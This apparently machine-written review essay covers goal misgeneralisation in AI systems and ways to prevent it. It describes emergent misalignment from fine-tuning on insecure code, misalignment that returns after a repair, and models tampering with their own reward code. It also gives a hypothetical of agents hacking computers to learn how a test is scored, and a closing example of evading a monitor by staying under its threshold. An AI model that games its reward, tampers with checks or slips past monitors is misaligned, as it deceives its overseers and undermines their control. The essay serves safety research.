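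The examples were correct, and the prompt told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables. Gopher could clearly do the sum. Shah and colleagues describe its misgeneralised goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. This meets their definition, but asking and then answering is also a very simple routine, so calling it a goal adds little. The example also uses the term "training" loosely, because Gopher picked up the pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights.

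Shah and colleagues were less sure about InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, its answer included targeting less busy areas, hiding items in clothing and switching bar codes. They speculated that the fine-tuning questions were mostly innocent ones, for which an informative answer was always right, and that the model might have learned to be informative even when it should refuse.

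InstructGPT was competent, and its behaviour fits the goal "give an informative answer". But its developers had told their raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters might have preferred the shoplifting tips to a refusal. One developer guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent. Without those ratings, nobody can tell whether the model misgeneralised or learned what the raters had rewarded.

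### Emergent misalignment

More recent experiments show that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding requests answered with insecure code. The models learned to write insecure code, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

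It did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational code was insecure too, so the models must have responded to something else in the examples, such as the apparent reason for writing the code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each field. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers from any one field made it misaligned to a similar degree, and more misaligned than training on insecure code did. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in four model families, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5.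 In that test, GPT-4o scored 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions.

These models could still answer questions and write code, but the feedback was not correct in the usual sense, because the researchers deliberately trained them to give bad answers. It is as if designers rewarded the robot vacuum for scratching table legs and were surprised to find that it also knocked over vases. On Shah and colleagues' definition, the models' bad behaviour is not goal misgeneralisation, even though it spread well beyond the training task.

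Another experiment by Betley's group comes closer to goal misgeneralisation. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that even harmless training data, such as outdated names for birds, could unexpectedly change the identity a model appeared to adopt. If the designers wanted the old names, the feedback was correct and the wider change was a failure of generalisation, though an altered identity isn't necessarily a goal.

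It is also hard to attribute a single goal to the models trained on insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The researchers could predict some of this variation from the models' internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning, so the variation depended partly on what the models had already learned. Other studies have found internal features linked to a "persona", or character, that help cause the effect. A model that plays a nasty character may behave badly in many ways without working towards any particular outcome.

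Researchers also disagree about how closely these experiments resemble ordinary training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data* discusses work by Minder and colleagues, who argue that training on narrow data alone is unrealistic and recommend mixing in harmless data. A company that trained its vacuum cleaner only to scratch furniture would learn little about the effects of normal training.

### When later training hides the problem

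A follow-up experiment bears on the objection that people would notice a fault and correct it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when the instructions at the start of the conversation resembled the code it was trained on, it gave misaligned answers to two of the test's eight questions, though with low probability.

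A developer who ran only the standard test would have concluded that the repair had worked. The vacuum cleaner might stop raiding pots in the company's test flat but continue in homes that looked like the ones where it had learned to do so. The experiment shows that later training can stop bad behaviour in a standard test without removing it completely. It doesn't show that a misgeneralised goal would survive in the same way, because the bad behaviour here came from deliberately bad training data.

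Brown and Young also found that their maze agents kept traces of the first goal they learned. They connect this with how developers train advanced language models, first on text, then on examples and human preferences, and then on tasks with checkable answers. This connection makes it reasonable to study the order of training, but small agents that look for coloured shapes can't show how strongly early goals persist in a language model.

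### From small cheats to tampering with the reward

In some experiments, models trained with a faulty reward behave in ways that go beyond what was rewarded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses one by Denison and colleagues, who trained models in environments that rewarded minor cheating, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function.

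The paper treats this as a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. The reward in the early environments was wrong because it favoured flattery. But flattering a user doesn't require changing any code, so the tampering also depended on how the models generalised. A goal of getting a high reward by any available means would explain both behaviours, but so would a general readiness to cheat, and the tampering was too rare to show which explanation is right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also allows that one system can have both faults, so finding a bad reward doesn't rule out a misgeneralised goal.

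*Innocuous-Seeming Data* cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) among researchers who have reproduced emergent misalignment with other training data, from reward hacks to bad medical advice. A reward hack scores well without doing the intended task. If training rewards such hacks, the feedback is already wrong, whatever else the model learns from them.

Suppose that AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's computers to find out how the test was scored. The agents' competence and apparent purpose wouldn't show that their goal had misgeneralised, because their interest in the scoring could come from training that rewarded high scores however they got them. To tell whether it had, investigators would need to know which behaviour training had rewarded, and how the agents acted when a high score and the intended task called for different actions.

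### How strong is the evidence for language models?

Whether a model that learned to harm its users from training on insecure code shows goal misgeneralisation depends partly on the definition. Bengio and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a training failure in which a system learns a goal consistent with its training data but generalises incorrectly to new data. Unlike Shah and colleagues, they don't explicitly require correct feedback, so the model could count if we could attribute the goal of harming users to it. Under Shah and colleagues' narrower definition, the faulty training data would rule it out.

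In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* found little evidence that goal misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI, although researchers had observed it in narrower systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats the game experiments as evidence about narrow systems but describes their extension to language models as contested.

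In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to a loss of human control. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in real use. They rated the evidence for goal misgeneralisation "weakly plausible" because it came from narrow experiments, few studies, or both. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that the failure will occur. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues warn that such assessments may lag behind what the newest models can do.

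## Ways to prevent or catch the failure

The designers could start by training the robot in homes with plants. They could also generate each training home at random from as wide a range as possible, with different floor plans, batteries and houseplants, which engineers call domain randomisation. In CoinRun, agents went for the coin far more reliably once it was moved in 2% of the training levels, though two of the maze games needed about 10%.

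### What wider training leaves to the designers

Adding plants would not always protect the soil, because with a 60-minute battery the bag-filler and the cleaner both score 60. The designers also have to include a penalty for the harm in the reward. If they subtract one point for each gram of soil, the bag-filler loses 500 points in that home and scores −440, while the cleaner still scores 60.

Somebody has to think of plants before the robot goes on sale, and a penalty for lost soil does nothing for a cat's litter tray. Longer training is a weak substitute. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the game where the cheese usually lies on a dish. When one level in 1,000 separated the two, standard training gradually stopped producing the fault after 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps did less good than most of their regret-based methods did within 200 million.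 (Longer episodes did help in Monster Gridworld, but only because they showed the agent new situations.)

### Minimax regret

With domain randomisation, the robot meets each kind of home as often as the designers happen to generate it. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the homes. The adversary is a second program that looks for homes where the robot falls furthest short of the best possible score. That shortfall is the regret:

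$$G(\pi;h)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';h)-V(\pi;h)$$

The bag-filler's regret is the gap between its score and the cleaner's. The gap is largest, at 50 g, when the home has a plant and the battery lasts 25 to 30 minutes, so an adversary free to choose the conditions would keep choosing those. Once the robot learned to clean the floor there, its regret would fall, and the adversary would look for other conditions where its regret was high.

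Let Λ be a mix of homes and G(π; Λ) the average regret over that mix. The training looks for a policy whose regret is as small as possible under the worst mix for that policy. Suppose it finds one within ε of the minimum:

$$\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)\;\le\;\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon$$

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues then covers whatever mix of homes the customers have:

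$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}})\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{use}})-\varepsilon$$

In words, the robot's average score in customers' homes is within ε of the best possible, however many of those homes have plants. This holds because the adversary could have chosen the customers' mix of homes, so the robot's regret there can't exceed its regret under the worst mix. The minimum in the first formula is zero, because a policy that can act differently depending on which home it is in can be the best policy in all of them. The robot's regret in customers' homes is therefore at most ε.

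If one training home in 200 has a plant, the bag-filling robot that Theorem 1 allows has an average regret of 0.005. But in minimax training, the adversary can choose a home with a plant every time. The robot's regret there is 1, so minimax training with a tolerance of 0.01 would reject it.

The guarantee covers only homes that the adversary can choose, and it assumes that the adversary finds the worst mix of them. If the adversary falls short of that, the bound weakens in proportion. A real vacuum cleaner also sees only part of the house, so there may be no policy that is best in every home. Abdel Sadek and colleagues handle this by adding the unavoidable regret to the bound.

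The adversary needs to look for high regret rather than low scores. If the robot starts in a locked cupboard, every policy scores zero, so the robot can't learn anything from that home. The researchers tried an adversary that looked for low scores in the game with the cheese in the corner. In most of their training set-ups, about 80% of the levels it stored were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents trained this way did not become competent even in ordinary levels.

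### How well it worked in the maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods in their three maze games. One method, robust prioritised level replay, keeps a store of the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret. Sometimes it generates new levels and estimates the agent's regret on them, and sometimes it trains the agent on stored levels. The other method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall or the mouse's starting point.

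With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with even fewer. Domain randomisation needed about 10%. The adversaries found the rare distinguishing levels and used them much more often than random sampling would have. The best combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In the two cheese games, the regret-based runs took around 80 minutes instead of 40.

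The exact calculation was possible because a computer can work out the best route through a small maze. In most tasks nobody knows the best possible score, so the researchers also tested an estimate, which subtracted the agent's current average score in a level from the highest score it had ever achieved there. In *Keys and Chests*, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so an agent was unlikely to score highly there by chance.

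The vacuum cleaner could fail in the same way. Suppose the bag-filler has a 25-minute battery and always goes straight to the pot. Its highest score and current score in that home are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 50 g. The adversary would therefore drop that home, even though it reveals the fault.

The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were missing or too rare for the adversary to find. ACCEL still succeeded when it could create such levels by altering existing ones, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. For the vacuum cleaner, the designers would therefore need to include plants among the objects that the home-generating program can add, but they wouldn't need to guess that plants matter or how often to use them.

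### The reward still has to be right

Regret depends on the reward, so an adversary with a wrong reward would choose the wrong homes. Company B, for example, rewarded the weight of the bag. When the robot has a 25-minute battery and the home has a plant, that formula gives the cleaner a regret of 450 and the bag-filler none, so the adversary would choose homes with plants and train the robot to fill its bag from them.

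A reward for a clean floor is safer but incomplete. A robot could leave the plant pot alone when its battery is short and empty it when there is time to clean the floor as well. Its regret would be zero in every home, so it would satisfy Theorem 2 even though it kills plants. Its regret would rise only if the reward included something like the soil penalty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose method relies on a correct reward in distinguishing levels, suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in those levels.

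### Keeping several objectives open

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used the game *CoinRun* to test a method that treats the goal as uncertain. Their agent first trained with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, recording the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. An algorithm called ACE compared these recordings with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end.

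A person could then compare two pictures, each showing a situation that scored highly under one candidate, and choose the right candidate. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels with the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent that had no human answer and maximised the average of the two candidates. They tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

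| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

One human choice raised the success rate by about 12.6 percentage points over standard training. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, despite the word "solving" in the paper's subtitle, and the figures don't separate levels where it ignored the coin from levels where it died on the way. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it finds its candidates, and Armstrong worked at the company behind it. The paper also discusses DivDis, a published method for classifiers. DivDis trains one network with several outputs and penalises them for giving overlapping information about unlabelled data.

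Averaging would work less well for the vacuum cleaner. In CoinRun, an agent can often collect the coin on its way to the right, but a robot with a 25-minute battery has to divide its time between the pot and the floor. Emptying the pot scores 500 on "full bag" and 0 on "clean floor", an average of 250. Cleaning the floor scores 50 on both, so the "prudent" robot would empty the pot. Dividing each score by the best possible score on that measure narrowly reverses the result, with the pot averaging 0.5 and the floor 0.55.

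### Asking when the objectives disagree

Whenever its candidate objectives call for different actions, the robot could ask its owner instead of averaging the objectives. In a home without a plant, "clean floor" and "full bag" both lead it to vacuum the floor, so it doesn't ask. When it reaches a potted plant, "full bag" favours vacuuming the soil, while "clean floor" favours driving past, so the robot stops and sends the owner a picture. If the owner tells it to leave the plant alone, it can drop "full bag" and continue with the floor.

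A robot that asked only when the expected benefit outweighed the delay might not ask. Suppose it gives each objective a probability of one half and counts a gram the same under both. Without asking, its best plan is to empty the pot, with an expected score of 250. If it asks and gets an instant answer, it can score 500 or 50, depending on the answer, for an average of 275. Each minute of waiting lowers the score by 20 g under one objective and 2 g under the other, or 11 g on average. If the owner takes more than about 2 minutes and 15 seconds to answer, the robot expects a higher score from emptying the pot without asking. A fixed rule to ask whenever the candidate objectives lead to different plans would avoid this.

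The fixed rule has a gap too. With a 60-minute battery, the robot could finish the floor and still have time to empty the pot. Emptying it would then make no difference to "clean floor", so the two objectives would no longer conflict and the robot would empty the pot without asking. The method also needs the right objective to be among the candidates. If the owner cares about the plant, neither "clean floor" nor "full bag" fully describes the goal.

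The LessWrong post *alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly* describes a similar procedure for CoinRun. The agent would start with roughly equal confidence in "coin" and "far right", try each or ask a person, and update its beliefs until it was reasonably sure. The post argues that an agent capable of this is unlikely to suffer serious misgeneralisation, while one incapable of it couldn't do science and so would usually be less dangerous. But an agent that can run such a test may have no reason to. A robot whose objective is already to fill its bag isn't uncertain about what it wants. Trying each option could also kill the plant, and after the sale there may be no reward to show the robot which option was right.

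Asking also relies on a person who can judge the answer. An owner can see whether a pot is empty, but Friedl and colleagues consider an AI system that should label faults in computer code too subtle for the human evaluator to detect. The evaluator's answer could then be wrong as well.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A robot without a list of candidate objectives could ask for help whenever it seems to be in an unfamiliar situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and an "expert" agent with the coin in random places. They then put the first agent in 1,000 levels with the coin moved and let it ask the expert what to do next.

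The researchers first used five measures of how unsure the agent was about its action, such as the probability it gave its most likely choice, to decide when it should ask for help. With each measure, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked rarely. But it usually asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. A robot vacuum that behaved like this would empty the pot before asking what to do next.

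The thresholds give a clue to the problem. One threshold, for example, had the agent ask whenever its confidence fell to the level of its least confident 20% of training steps. In the new levels, it still asked about 20% of the time, so moving the coin had hardly changed how often the agent was unsure.

They then trained an anomaly detector, a program that learns what ordinary observations look like and gives unusual ones a high score. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the scene than on the raw image. But asking at random moments did about as well as the detector, and clearly better than the five measures of uncertainty. Random requests probably helped because many came early, before the agent had passed the coin.

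The researchers also trained two policies on the test levels themselves to see how much better the timing could be. These policies decided only whether the agent or the expert should act, and both did far better than the other methods. The one that received the image handed control to the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the first agent's internal representation did so 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, usually near ledges, where the expert could guide the jump. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's representation did not include the coin at all. A robot trained without plants may likewise have no internal representation of a plant, so its own uncertainty would give no warning.

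These policies aren't a practical remedy, because designers don't usually have the new situations to train on. The expert was also another trained agent that answered instantly, and the researchers measured the burden of asking for help only as the share of steps on which the agent asked. That share matters a great deal when the adviser is human. Suppose the vacuum cleaner makes one decision a second for 25 minutes and asks about 10% of them. If each of its 150 questions took ten seconds to answer, the owner would spend 25 minutes answering them, which might be longer than vacuuming the floor by hand would take.

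Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, developed a mathematical version for errors that nobody can repair. Let μ(x_t, y_t) be the chance that action y_t avoids such an error in situation x_t. The agent tries to maximise the chance of avoiding one at every step:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(x_t,y_t)$$

Small risks add up over many runs because the chances of avoiding harm multiply. A robot with a 99.9% chance of sparing the plants on each daily run has only about a 69% chance of sparing them for a year. In the model, the agent can ask a mentor what to do, and the aim is to do nearly as well as the mentor in the long run.

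Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor calls an action safe in one situation, it is probably safe in similar ones. An answer about the fern would then help with the cactus, whereas Marklund and colleagues assumed it would reveal nothing about the cactus. How reasonable this is depends on what the robot treats as similar. If a low planter looks like a dusty patch of floor, permission to vacuum the floor could lead the robot to vacuum the planter. The mentor must also be good, unlike the anti-expert bot that Shah and colleagues used.

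### Using language to state the goal or judge behaviour

The designers could also tell the robot its goal in words. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a 2023 master's thesis by Giulio Starace on whether natural-language task descriptions can bias an agent towards the intended goal. The robot's instructions would need to vary in training. If it always heard "clean the floor" in homes without plants, it could ignore the words and still get full reward for filling its bag.

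Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model as a supervisor. They trained a maze agent with the cheese near the top right corner and paused after two-thirds of the 75 million training steps. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 records of the agent's behaviour and asked how it might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

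The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of runs. GPT-4 chose the run presented second in 56% of pairs, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences. The agent finished its training in the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the original reward.

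They repeated this for different sizes of the region where the cheese could appear. The method improved performance in new mazes for seven sizes and made no difference for three. The improvement was largest at size 4. Performance did not improve at size 1 because the cheese was always in the same place, so going to the corner and going to the cheese were the same behaviour.

Homes without plants are like the mazes at size 1. GPT-4 might suggest testing the vacuum cleaner with plants and prefer the runs in which the pot stayed full. But if the robot then went back to homes without plants, it would have no pots to empty, so the new reward would have nothing to correct. If the company could train the robot in homes with plants, that would be better. Nait El Barj and Sautory designed their method for cases where designers can't change the training environment or can't get a reward for the new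 environment.

The language model could judge runs through a maze even though it was poor at solving mazes itself. GPT-4 solved only 10% of 50 mazes, but it correctly judged whether the cheese was reached in 77% of 100 runs. Half of those runs reached the cheese, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. GPT-4 also needed help to single out the problem that mattered. One of its answers listed eight possible weaknesses, including irregular mazes and changing starting points, and the researchers followed up only the position of the cheese.

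Later work has extended language-model supervision to more complicated tasks, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of AI agents built on language models, finds important gaps. Process reward models score each step of a system's reasoning instead of only its final answer. Most of the evidence for them comes from mathematics, and the review says it does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. That is harder because driving forward, avoiding the table and switching on the suction may each look correct, even when the robot vacuum is on its way to a plant. The review also says nobody has established whether constitutional training, which uses written principles to train a model, works over long tasks.

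### Policies that people can read

If the designers could read its policy, they might notice a fault before selling the robot. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree to control an agent. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, such as "Is there a wall ahead? If so, turn right."

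Engineers often make a decision tree by training a neural network and then copying its behaviour, but the copy can differ from the original. SYMPOL trains the tree directly, so people can read the same policy that runs. In tests, trees made by other methods scored much worse than the models they came from, while SYMPOL's trees lost almost no performance. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, few enough for a person to inspect.

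The researchers used SYMPOL to train an agent in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved it consistently, but its decision tree showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. It had learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with both in random places, and the new tree showed that the agent now recognised the goal and walked into it.

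Reading the policy revealed the fault before any test in a new grid. Strictly, getting stuck is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralisation, but the example still shows that a readable policy can expose a shortcut, which is useful for catching either kind of failure.

For the vacuum cleaner, a rule such as "stay where the bag is gaining weight fastest" would be an obvious warning. A rule such as "drive towards loose brown particles" would be easier to overlook, because the designers would have to realise that it also describes soil. Readable trees can also perform worse than neural networks. In a simulated moon landing, SYMPOL averaged −57 while a neural network averaged 241. Marton (2026) notes in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree-based models have significant limitations with images and text. A robot that steers by camera would probably need a neural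 network at least to interpret the images, and the fault could be in that network.

### Monitoring in use

Once the robot is in customers' homes, the company can still watch for signs of the fault. Trinh and colleagues' anomaly detector monitored what the agent saw. A simpler monitor for the vacuum cleaner would weigh the bag. Floor dust adds 2 g a minute and soil adds 20 g, so the robot could stop and alert its owner if the bag gained more than 5 g in any minute. It would take at most about 20 g of soil from the pot before stopping, instead of 500 g. It would also stop when it vacuumed up spilled sugar, and the owner would have to tell it to carry on.

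Another kind of monitor checks a plan before the robot carries it out. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and use an estimator to reject bad ones. The estimator mainly estimates whether the agent can reach a target. This would stop a robot from setting off for dust behind a locked door, but not for a pot of soil in the middle of the room, which is easy to reach. To reject the pot, the estimator would also have to evaluate whether the robot should go there.

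The bag alarm works because the designers already know about soil and how fast it fills the bag. A robot could still avoid setting it off by spending ten seconds of every minute at the pot and the rest on the floor. It would collect exactly 5 g a minute and take about 83 g of soil in 25 minutes. Penalising the robot in further training whenever the alarm went off would discourage it from emptying the pot quickly, but not from taking the soil slowly.
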